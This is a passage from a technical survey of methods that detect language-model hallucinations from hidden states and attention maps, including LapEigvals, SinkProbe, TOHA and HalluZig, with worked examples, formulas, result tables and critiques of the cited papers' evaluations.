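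Obeso and colleagues found better transfer than Orgad and colleagues did. Probes trained on long text worked well on short questions and also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, but probes trained on short questions did not work well on long text. The transfer was probably better because the training data was broader, with thousands of prompts on science, biography, citations and law rather than one dataset with a fixed format.

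### Samples or labels

All these methods need hidden states, but they differ in how much work comes before deployment and how much comes with each answer.

| Method | Work for each answer | Data needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, effective rank | About ten sampled answers | None, except to set a threshold |
| D-Score | One pass | Labeled texts to choose the layer, $\tau$ and threshold |
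| EigenTrack | One pass and repeated spectra | Labeled answers |
| SAPLMA | One pass | Labeled statements |
| Semantic entropy probe | One pass | Ten sampled answers per training question |
| PRISM | An extra pass with the added question | Labeled statements |
| Entity probe | One pass, during generation | Long answers with each entity checked |

Training a semantic entropy probe on 2,000 questions takes 20,000 sampled answers, as many as EigenScore uses on its first 2,000 user questions, so a busy service soon saves computation by using a probe. For a small service, or one whose questions change often, sampling may take less work than collecting new labels, especially since a probe can fail on a new kind of question without any visible sign.

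The hidden states can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer, as in Tan and colleagues' check with a second model. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model could detect invented entities in text from other models. A developer who gets only text from a commercial service could therefore run it through an open model and apply a probe to that model's hidden states.

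## Treating attention maps as graphs and taking their Laplacian

Hidden states hold what a model has computed at each token, while attention maps show which tokens that information came from. One forward pass over a question and its answer produces all the maps.

### AttentionScore

In 2024, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, reduced each attention map to the logarithm of its determinant. This takes almost no computation. An attention map is lower triangular, meaning that every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The diagonal entry $a_{ii}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on itself. For a text of $T$ tokens and a layer with $H$ heads, the resulting AttentionScore is

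$$\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log a^{(h)}_{ii}.$$

Take a single head with this map for three tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $1 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. Its natural logarithm is −2.81, and dividing by the number of tokens, three, gives a score of −0.94.

On FAVA, AttentionScore had an AUROC of 0.72 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.58 for LLM-Check's hidden-state score and 0.59 for EigenScore. AttentionScore took 0.22 seconds per text for all 32 layers, while EigenScore took 98 seconds, including the time to sample its answers.

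The score needs no training, but it requires choosing a layer, and Sriramanan and colleagues found that performance can vary widely from layer to layer. The FAVA results come from layer 21 for Llama 2, layer 19 for Vicuna and layer 23 for Llama 3. On summaries from RAGTruth, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.64, depending on which model wrote the summary.

### LapEigvals

LapEigvals, a method from Binkowski and colleagues, keeps the heads separate and uses a trained classifier to weight them. It also uses the attention between different tokens.

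1. Run the model over the question and answer, and collect the attention map of every head in every layer.
2. For each token $i$, compute a degree $d_i$, the average attention it receives from the tokens that can attend to it. These are the token itself and all later ones. If there are $m_i$ of them, then

$$d_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{u \ge i} a_{ui}.$$

3. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and compute the Laplacian $L = D - A$.
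4. Sort the eigenvalues of $L$ and keep the $k$ largest for each head.
5. Join the values from all heads into one list, and compress it to 512 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces correlated features with a smaller number of combinations that keep most of the variation.
6. Train a logistic regression on answers labeled right or wrong.

The degree must be computed from the columns of the map because every row sums to 1, so row sums would give all tokens the same degree. The columns are averaged because many more tokens can attend to the start of a text than to its end, and plain column sums would mostly reflect position. With $k=100$, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B produce 102,400 numbers per answer before compression.

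The tests used six sets of questions, from 817 in TruthfulQA to 10,000 in HaluEval, and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5). GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers against the reference answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B with answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Features | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
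| AttentionScore, untrained | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Log-determinant of each head, trained | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Eigenvalues of the raw maps, trained | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| LapEigvals, trained | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

Most of the improvement comes from training. The first two rows use the same log-determinants, but AttentionScore adds them up, while the trained version gives each head its own weight. On TriviaQA, training raises the AUROC from 0.532 to 0.842. Switching to the Laplacian adds another 0.047.

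These figures come from single training runs, and the table shows each method's best result across five values of $k$. Picking the best $k$ probably inflates the results a little, but it doesn't explain the advantage over raw eigenvalues, since on TriviaQA LapEigvals with $k=5$ still beat raw eigenvalues with $k=100$. Using all layers worked better than using the best single layer. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.895 across four prompts. When the probe was tested on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on, its AUROC fell about as much as it did for the other attention-based probes, and transfer involving TruthfulQA was poor for every method.

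A trained LapEigvals probe also works only with the model it was trained on or another model with the same number of layers and heads, and the text must contain at least $k$ tokens.

### The eigenvalues are sink scores minus self-attention

The Laplacian in LapEigvals is triangular too, because subtracting a triangular matrix from a diagonal one leaves zeros above the diagonal. The eigenvalues of $L$ are the solutions of $\det(L - \lambda I) = 0$. For a triangular matrix with diagonal entries $\ell_{ii}$, this determinant is the product

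$$(\ell_{11} - \lambda)(\ell_{22} - \lambda)\cdots(\ell_{TT} - \lambda),$$

which is zero exactly when $\lambda$ equals one of the diagonal entries. The eigenvalues can therefore be read off the diagonal as $d_i - a_{ii}$, with no further calculation.

In the three-token map, the first column sums to 2.3 over three tokens, the second to 0.5 over two, and the third to 0.2 over one.

| Token | Average attention received | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
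|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 | 1 | −0.233 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Two of the eigenvalues are negative, which cannot happen with the Laplacian of an ordinary undirected graph. The zero eigenvalue also doesn't indicate whether the graph has separate parts, because the last token always has an eigenvalue of 0, since it receives attention only from itself.

The second column of the table has another name in research on attention sinks, the tokens that draw much attention from later tokens while carrying little meaning. The usual example is the marker that many models place at the start of every text. The average attention a token receives is its sink score $s_i$. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, pointed out that this is the same quantity as the degree in LapEigvals.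 Since $d_i = s_i$, each eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{ii},$$

a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. Anyone implementing this should check the denominator. The 2026 paper divides by $T-i$, which matches the $m_i$ of LapEigvals only if the first token has number 0. With the paper's own numbering, which starts at 1, the formula would divide by zero for the last token.

An attention map is triangular, so the raw eigenvalues in the earlier comparison are the self-attention weights, here 1, 0.3 and 0.2. LapEigvals outperforms them because it adds information about the attention that tokens receive from one another.

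Separating a token's own attention from the rest shows when an eigenvalue is positive. If $r_i$ is the average attention that token $i$ receives from later tokens only, then

$$s_i - a_{ii} = \frac{m_i - 1}{m_i}\,(r_i - a_{ii}).$$

The eigenvalue is positive when later tokens attend to token $i$ more, on average, than it attends to itself. The first token always attends to itself with weight 1, so its eigenvalue cannot exceed zero. The start marker is usually the strongest attention sink, but it therefore often ranks low in LapEigvals and can drop out of the list when $k$ is small.

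### SinkProbe

The 2026 paper uses the identity to build a simpler detector, SinkProbe, which leaves out the subtraction and trains a logistic regression on the $k$ largest sink scores of each head. Without the subtraction, the start marker's score remains the largest.

The tests covered four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, including two of math word problems (GSM8K and UMWP). SinkProbe had the highest AUROC of the attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, often by about 1%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on six of the datasets are typical.

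| Dataset | AttentionScore | LapEigvals | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.770 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| NQ-Open | 0.677 | 0.787 | 0.789 |
| SQuAD | 0.656 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.704 | 0.757 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.824 |
| UMWP | 0.722 | 0.834 | 0.879 |

Except on UMWP, the leads over LapEigvals are small. On NQ-Open the gap is 0.002, while the results for the five train-test splits have a standard deviation of 0.026. Subtracting self-attention therefore does not help much, so a builder can skip the Laplacian and average the columns. Other attention-based methods, including one based on topological features, also came close. On UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, trained log-determinants beat SinkProbe by 0.809 to 0.757.

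AttentionScore does much better here than in the LapEigvals paper, with an AUROC of 0.678 compared with 0.532 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The answers were generated and labeled separately for each paper, so differences in set-up probably explain the gap. The untrained score may therefore be weak rather than useless, but training still improves detection a great deal.

When Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz trained the probe with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, it kept only 1% to 4% of the features. For Llama-3.2-3B on NQ-Open, it kept 204 of 6,720. Most of the benefit came from the five largest sink scores per head. The largest score nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, usually the start marker, but lower-ranked sinks are more often in the generated answer, especially in mathematics problems.

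It is less clear why sinks should be related to errors. A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, which holds the information the token passes on. Typical sinks have short value vectors, so they contribute little even when they receive most of the attention. The probe seems to rely on sinks that are exceptions to this pattern. In the middle layers, where the probe's weights were largest, the output vectors at the tokens it relied on were also longer for wrong answers than for right ones. This is a correlation, and the paper makes no causal claim.

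*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) repeated the LapEigvals procedure using the 16 leading eigenvalues of another matrix derived from attention instead of the Laplacian. These eigenvalues often matched or beat the Laplacian features when both methods used few eigenvalues, but a larger set of Laplacian features could match or beat them.

### The bottleneck explanation

Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because they suspected that hallucinations occur when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens. In an ordinary graph, Laplacian eigenvalues such as the Fiedler value reveal bottlenecks. They found that the eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads on TriviaQA, compared with 80% for AttentionScore. This difference alone doesn't show that bottlenecks cause hallucinations.

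The identity removes most of the support for this explanation. Each eigenvalue depends on a column average and a diagonal entry, so it cannot register which tokens attend to which. Consider two maps for four tokens:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0&0\\0.7&0.1&0.2&0\\0.1&0.7&0.1&0.1 \end{pmatrix},\quad
A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0&0\\0.4&0.4&0.2&0\\0.4&0.4&0.1&0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

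In $A_1$, token 3 attends mostly to token 1 and token 4 mostly to token 2, so the graph has a bottleneck: two pairs with only weak links between them. In $A_2$, tokens 3 and 4 divide their attention evenly between tokens 1 and 2, which removes the bottleneck. Both matrices have the same column sums and diagonals, so LapEigvals gives −0.525, −0.333, −0.05 and 0 for each.

Errors may still involve disturbed information flow, since attention that goes to a sink is not available for the rest of the text. The SinkProbe paper gives a similar explanation. But the accuracy of LapEigvals is not evidence of bottlenecks in the graph-theoretic sense.

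Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, measured bottlenecks more directly, using conductance. For each way of splitting a graph into two groups, they divide the total weight of the links between the groups by the total degree of the smaller group. The conductance is the lowest value over all splits, so a low conductance means that part of the graph is nearly cut off from the rest. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large graphs, and the experiments used an estimate.

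The link between conductance and errors changed direction between datasets. Wrong answers had low conductance on HaluEval, as the bottleneck explanation predicts, but high conductance on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, which means attention was spread thinly. After adjustment for answer length, the AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, but the labels were used to determine whether a high or low value indicates an error. A detector based on conductance would need labeled examples from its own task to determine this.

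### Symmetrised attention graphs

A Laplacian that does register bottlenecks can be obtained by averaging the attention map with its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped:

$$W = \tfrac12\,(A + A^{\top}), \qquad L = D - W,$$

where $D$ now holds the row sums of $W$. This is an ordinary undirected graph, and the theorem about zero eigenvalues applies again. For the two four-token maps, the eigenvalues are as follows.

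| Map | LapEigvals | Eigenvalues after symmetrising |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$, two weakly linked pairs | −0.525, −0.333, −0.05, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 |
| $A_2$, no bottleneck | −0.525, −0.333, −0.05, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |

The Fiedler value is 0.2 with the bottleneck and 0.5 without it. However, $L$ is no longer triangular, so finding its eigenvalues requires an eigendecomposition, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of tokens. Most methods of this kind first average the heads in each layer, which leaves 32 matrices instead of 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B but discards the differences between heads that LapEigvals uses.

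*CHORD* (2026) uses the name LapEigvals for a different calculation. It compares detectors that are trained on one model and tested on another. Its version of LapEigvals symmetrises the attention maps, normalises the Laplacian, takes the smallest non-trivial eigenvalues instead of the largest, and summarises the heads of each layer by their mean and standard deviation. This makes the feature lists compatible across models with different numbers of heads, but the eigenvalues no longer equal the sink scores.

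Symmetrising also discards the direction of attention. A map and its transpose have the same symmetrised version, so any score computed from that version's eigenvalues is the same for both. Dahlem and colleagues prove this for a broad class of spectral scores and include LapEigvals, apparently by mistake, since LapEigvals does not symmetrise. Transposing the three-token map changes the LapEigvals values from −0.233, −0.05 and 0 to 0, 0.2 and 0.133. The theorem also matters less in practice for models that write from left to right, because their attention can only go backwards and the transposed map never occurs.

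### Graph signal measures

Graph signal processing can combine the symmetrised graph with the hidden states. It treats each entry of the hidden state as a signal $x$, a list with one number per token, and examines how smoothly $x$ varies along the graph's links. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) applies several standard measures.

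Dirichlet energy is $x^{\top}Lx$, the weighted sum of squared differences used in the proof about zero eigenvalues. It is low when strongly linked tokens have similar values. In the graph of $A_1$, the signal $(1,0,1,0)$ has the same value within each strongly linked pair, and its energy is 0.2. The signal $(1,1,0,0)$ has different values within each pair, and its energy is 0.8. The energy of a whole layer is the sum of the energies of all the hidden-state entries.

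The other two measures break the signal into parts, one for each eigenvector of $L$. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the graph, like low notes, and those with large eigenvalues change sharply between linked tokens. If $s_m$ is the squared size of the part that belongs to eigenvector $m$, its share is $p_m = s_m / \sum_r s_r$. Then

$$\text{spectral entropy} = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m, \qquad \text{high-frequency energy ratio} = \sum_{m > K} p_m .$$

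Spectral entropy is low when a few eigenvectors account for nearly all the signal. The high-frequency energy ratio is the share of the signal above a cut-off $K$. In the example, the signal $(1,0,1,0)$ divides evenly between the eigenvalues 0 and 0.2, so its spectral entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With $K=2$, its high-frequency ratio is 0. For $(1,1,0,0)$, half of the signal lies at the eigenvalue 0.8, so the ratio is 0.5.

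Noël's main experiments used three small models of the GPT-2 family. In the final layer, the high-frequency ratio was 0.12 to 0.14 for true statements and 0.20 to 0.22 for logical contradictions such as "Two plus two equals seven". Statements that were false in meaning but not contradictory, which are closer to the errors users encounter, scored almost the same as true ones on the main measures. The only consistent difference was a slightly higher Fiedler value, for example 0.81 compared with 0.77 for true statements in GPT-2.

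A detector that flags a high Fiedler value in the final layer reached 88.75% accuracy, compared with 75% for perplexity and 65% for a SelfCheckGPT-style method. But the test had only 80 statements, 50 true and 30 false, so the detector got 71 right and perplexity got 60. Calling every statement true would have scored 62.5%. Noël also tuned a separate threshold for each subject area, which risks overfitting with so few examples.

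The effect reversed in newer models. False statements had slightly lower Fiedler values in Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and in Qwen2.5-7B the average fell from 0.80 for true statements to 0.20 for false ones. A rule that flags high values would miss these errors. The measures may still be useful as inputs to a trained classifier, which can learn whether errors raise or lower them in each model. Noël later used four of the measures to check mathematical proofs, and *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) builds a similar graph to find faulty tool calls.

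### Free-Energy Signatures

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, argues that a few eigenvalues or summary measures leave out most of the spectrum. Free-Energy Signatures (FES) instead describes the whole spectrum of each layer's symmetrised, head-averaged Laplacian. Its starting point is the sum

$$Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k},$$

which is the trace of the heat kernel from Kernel Language Entropy, with $\beta$ in place of time. At $\beta = 0$ every eigenvalue counts equally. As $\beta$ grows, only eigenvalues near zero still count, and $Z$ approaches the number of separate parts in the graph. For the four-token maps at $\beta = 10$, $Z$ is 1.14 for $A_1$ and 1.01 for $A_2$, so the bottleneck is still visible.

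From $Z$, FES computes three quantities that physicists use to describe heat:

- the free energy, $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)$
- the entropy of the shares $p_k = e^{-\beta\lambda_k}/Z(\beta)$
- the heat capacity, $\beta^2$ times the variance of the eigenvalues under these shares.

The entropy here depends only on the eigenvalues, so it is a different quantity from Noël's spectral entropy, although both papers use the same name. FES calculates all three at 20 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100.

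It then adds 30 values of the spectral form factor, which captures how the eigenvalues are spaced. With $n$ eigenvalues, rescaled to $\hat\lambda_k$ so that the average gap is about 1, it is

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl|\sum_k e^{-it\hat\lambda_k}\Bigr|^2 .$$

This makes 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a model with 32 layers, and a logistic regression turns them into a score.

The spacing part comes from random matrix theory. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix tend to be spaced apart, whereas independent random points on a line often fall close together. One measure of this is the ratio of the smaller of two adjacent gaps to the larger, averaged over all such pairs. The theory predicts an average of 0.536 for the random matrix and 0.386 for independent points. On HaluEval, Khazem found averages of 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones across six models.

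This suggests scoring an answer, without any training, by the distance between its spectral form factor and that of a random matrix. The score's mean AUROC was 0.71. On the two mathematics datasets, however, correct answers were further from the random matrix than wrong ones, so a user still needs some labeled examples to know whether a large or small distance indicates an error.

With training, FES had the best average AUROC across six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets.

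| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.639 |
| LapEigvals, as re-run by Khazem | 0.698 |
| Four graph signal measures | 0.739 |
| FES | 0.763 |

Khazem's comparison is probably unfair to LapEigvals. Khazem describes LapEigvals as using a symmetrised Laplacian, which it does not, and gives the classifier ten eigenvalues per layer. The original LapEigvals takes eigenvalues from every head, so for Llama-3.1-8B it has 32 times as many features at the same $k$.

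Some of the FES results also conflict. The main table gives a mean AUROC of 0.763, but the tests that remove one component at a time give 0.798 for the full method, apparently on the same 36 combinations of model and dataset. Khazem also trained a probe on Llama-3-8B and applied it to five other models without retraining. On five of the six datasets, this transferred probe had a higher mean AUROC than probes trained and tested on the same model. On competition mathematics, for example, the means were 0.840 and 0.683. A probe should normally do worse on an unfamiliar model, so these figures need replication.

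### Answer length and computing cost

Answer length can distort any of these results, because the size of an attention map depends on the number of tokens. Dahlem and colleagues found that length alone separates the right and wrong answers supplied with HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.96, higher than the 0.86 that FES reached on HaluEval. The two figures are comparable only if FES scored the supplied answers, and Khazem mentions both supplied answers and answers generated by the models. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. In GPT-2, the second eigenvalue correlated with length at 0.78. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the AUROCs of spectral features by up to 0.28.

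LapEigvals and SinkProbe average over the tokens that can attend to each position, which removes the most obvious effect of text length. But a longer text still has more values from which the $k$ largest are taken, so length can still affect the detector's score. A builder should therefore report the AUROC of length alone alongside the detector's AUROC.

The triangular methods require less computation. Fast attention software usually avoids storing the maps, so all of these detectors require a slower setting. At two bytes per entry, the 1,024 maps of Llama-3.1-8B take about 2 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens and 33 gigabytes for 4,000. SinkProbe can reduce each map to its column averages as soon as a layer is finished, which keeps the peak for 1,000 tokens to about 64 megabytes. FES can also discard the maps layer by layer, but it has to compute eigenvalues as well. Khazem measured 12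 milliseconds per layer for texts of up to 512 tokens and 1.8 seconds per layer at 4,096, which adds up to nearly a minute for a 32-layer model. An approximation cut the time at 4,096 tokens to 0.07 seconds per layer and lowered the AUROC by 0.004.

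## Topological features and graph neural networks on attention graphs

Unlike LapEigvals and SinkProbe, two other kinds of detector keep information about which token attends to which. They do not compute eigenvalues. One measures the shape of the attention graph with tools from topology, and the other trains a neural network on the graph. Lookback Lens, which builds no graph, is a common baseline for both.

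### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, look for answers that depart from a prompt containing the right facts. For each head and each generated token, they compute the average attention weight $P$ on the prompt's tokens and the average weight $R$ on the tokens generated so far. The lookback ratio is

$$\frac{P}{P+R}.$$

Consider again the two four-token maps that LapEigvals cannot tell apart, with tokens 1 and 2 as the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 as the answer:

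$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0&0\\0.7&0.1&0.2&0\\0.1&0.7&0.1&0.1 \end{pmatrix},\quad
A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0.1&0.9&0&0\\0.4&0.4&0.2&0\\0.4&0.4&0.1&0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For token 4, $P$ is 0.4 and $R$ is 0.1 in both maps, so both ratios are 0.8. Lookback Lens measures how much attention goes back to the prompt, but not whether it goes to one token or spreads over many.

A logistic regression turns the ratios of all heads, averaged over a stretch of text, into a score. Chuang and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and its summaries of 1,000 CNN/DM news articles, in which GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. The AUROC was 0.912 on marked passages from question answering and fell to 0.853 when the same detector scored summaries. A probe on layer 28 did about as well, with 0.914 and 0.836.

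In practice nobody marks the passages in advance, so they also scored windows of eight tokens. On these windows, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.871 on question answering and 0.661 on summaries, and the probe had 0.973 and 0.577. The probe's 0.973 is suspicious because passages from one answer could land in both the training and the test data, as Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*.

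### Components, loops and persistence

Topological data analysis describes a graph by its connected components and loops, and by how long each lasts as the graph grows. When it is applied to an attention map, the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. The graph starts with no edges. As a threshold rises from 0, an edge joins each pair of tokens once the threshold reaches their distance.

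In $A_1$, the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 are at distance 0.3 and all other pairs are at 0.9. The four components become two at a threshold of 0.3 and one at 0.9. In $A_2$, four pairs are at distance 0.6 (1–3, 3–2, 2–4 and 4–1), so all the tokens join at that threshold, and the four edges form a loop. The last two edges appear at 0.9, and the loop disappears because, by the usual convention, three tokens that are all joined to each other form a filled triangle.

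The loop therefore lasts from 0.6 to 0.9. The length of this interval, 0.3, is the loop's persistence. The list of intervals for all components and loops is called a barcode. $A_1$ has no loop that lasts.

Each merger of two components ends one component interval and corresponds to one edge of the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes with the smallest total length. The tree has length 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5 for $A_1$ and 1.8 for $A_2$.

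### TOHA

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method that uses this tree to measure how closely an answer is connected to its prompt.

1. For one head, compute the distances between tokens.
2. Set all distances within the prompt to zero, which collapses the prompt into a single node.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree that joins the answer's tokens to that node.
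4. Divide its length by the number of answer tokens.
5. Average the result over up to ten selected heads.

$A_1$ scores (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3 and $A_2$ scores 0.6. Token 4 gives the prompt 80% of its attention in both maps, but in $A_2$ it has no single strong link.

Much of TOHA's score may be obtainable without computing a minimum spanning tree. Joining each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most always produces a tree, and the minimum spanning tree cannot be longer than this one. TOHA's score is therefore at most the average, over answer tokens, of 1 minus the token's largest attention weight on an earlier token. This average would be a good baseline, but the paper's comparisons do not include it.

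Bazarova and colleagues call TOHA training-free, although it needs 50 to 100 labeled answers to choose which attention heads to use. It ranks heads by how much higher they score on errors than on correct answers, then keeps the number of top heads that gives the best AUROC on the same labeled answers.

They tested five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They did not test Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B on the first two datasets in the table, which come from RAGTruth. Each range in the table shows how AUROC varies across the models.

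| Dataset | TOHA | SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.65–0.76 | 0.60–0.67 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.56–0.60 | 0.59–0.60 |
| CoQA | 0.79–0.92 | 0.75–0.95 |
| SQuAD | 0.77–0.96 | 0.75–0.83 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.65–0.69 | 0.61–0.75 |

The high figures for CoQA and SQuAD partly reflect how the researchers built the test sets. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and as an error only if it shared few words with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. They left out all other answers, which are the ones a detector would struggle with most. On RAGTruth, which has human labels, TOHA performs much closer to chance.

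Two ablations show where the signal comes from. The first left the prompt uncollapsed. AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.75 for two models, and on MS MARCO it fell below 0.4, so separating the prompt from the answer matters a great deal. The second replaced the tree with the lookback ratio and selected heads in the same way.

| Score | Llama 2 7B, CoQA | Llama 2 7B, XSum | Qwen2.5 7B, CoQA | Qwen2.5 7B, XSum |
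|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| TOHA | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Both rows use the same maps, labels and division into prompt and answer, so this is good evidence that the pattern of links carries information beyond the total amount of attention. It does not establish whether the tree is necessary or whether each token's strongest link would be enough.

Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which match the current pattern to earlier text and copy what followed it. When there is no match, they tend to attend to the first token. Bazarova and colleagues observed this more often in hallucinated answers. This behavior fits the score imperfectly. The first token belongs to the prompt, so a strong link to it shortens the tree, and the score can rise only if that link is weaker than the link to matching text would have been. Using the top four copying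 heads, without any labels, gave AUROCs of 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO for Llama 2 7B, and 0.77 and 0.66 for Mistral 7B.

TOHA needs one pass over the prompt and answer. In a timing test on 16 examples, it was about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT set to generate a single extra answer.

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) adapted the same idea to code in *CodeTD*. They added loops and self-attention to the features, used every head, and trained a classifier on programs that had passed or failed functional tests. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.864 on the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 0.817 for LapEigvals. On the harder BigCodeBench, the scores were 0.692 and 0.646. Program length alone scored 0.585 on HumanEval and 0.547 on BigCodeBench, so length explains little of the result.

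### HalluZig

TOHA treats each head separately. HalluZig, by Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, follows loops through the layers of the model. It averages the heads of each layer and keeps the strongest 10% of the attention weights as edges. Ordinary persistence requires a graph that only grows, but edges come and go between layers. Zigzag persistence allows both, by inserting a graph with the edges of both layers between each pair of neighbours:

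$$G_l \subseteq G_l \cup G_{l+1} \supseteq G_{l+1}.$$

If the loop 1–3–2–4 is present from layer 10 to layer 16 and the edge 2–4 is missing in layer 17, the loop ends at layer 17. HalluZig discards loops that last fewer than five layers, turns the layers where the remaining loops start and end into a 32-by-32 heat map, and trains a random forest on labeled answers. Samaga and colleagues suspected that correct answers produce stable loops and hallucinations produce many short-lived ones.

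Their main tables give the best of several runs. An appendix gives the means of five runs, which are a fairer guide.

| Dataset and model | AttentionScore | LapEigvals | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | – | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| FAVA, Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | – | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| NQ-Open, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| NQ-Open, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
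| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

On FAVA, HalluZig is compared with only one other attention-based method, AttentionScore, which is untrained. On NQ-Open, HalluZig's mean score is below that of LapEigvals for both models. It leads on TruthfulQA, but GPT-4o-mini gave 711 of the 817 answers the same label. A 20% test set then contains fewer than 20 examples of the rarer class, too few for a reliable AUROC.

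Answer length may also explain part of HalluZig's performance. Its graphs have no filled triangles, so the number of independent loops equals the number of edges, minus the number of nodes, plus the number of components. In a text of 200 tokens, the top 10% of the 19,900 pairs gives about 2,000 edges and therefore at least about 1,800 loops. With 400 tokens, there are about 8,000 edges and at least about 7,600 loops. Text length therefore almost determines the count in each layer, and only the way loops persist from layer to layer can carry much other information. Samaga and colleagues do not report the AUROC of length alone.

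The HalluZig paper compares its method with a version that analyses each layer separately. Following loops between layers raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 12.8 points. Tracking how the graphs change between layers therefore seems to help, but this comparison does not show whether graphs work better than simpler features.

HalluZig processes the answer once, but computing the topological features takes extra time. With the general algorithm, the running time can grow faster than the square of the number of nodes and edges, which Samaga and colleagues call the main limitation for long texts. They mention a near-linear algorithm for graphs but did not use it. The first 70% of the layers gave over 98% of the final F1 score, so using only those layers would reduce computation slightly.

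### Message passing and CHARM

Topological detectors apply a fixed recipe to the graph. A graph neural network learns from labeled examples what to compute. Each node starts with a list of numbers, and in each round of message passing it collects information from its neighbours and updates the list. Frasca and colleagues apply this to attention graphs in a detector called CHARM, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. One round computes

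$$h_i' = \mathrm{up}\Bigl(h_i,\ \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}\mathrm{msg}(h_j, x_{ij}, p_{ij})\Bigr).$$

Here $h_i$ is the list for token $i$, and the sum runs over the $n_i$ earlier tokens to which token $i$ has an edge. The edge features $x_{ij}$ are the attention weights between the two tokens in every head of every layer, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 numbers per edge. The mark $p_{ij}$ shows whether token $j$ belongs to the prompt or the answer. The functions msg and up are small trained neural networks.

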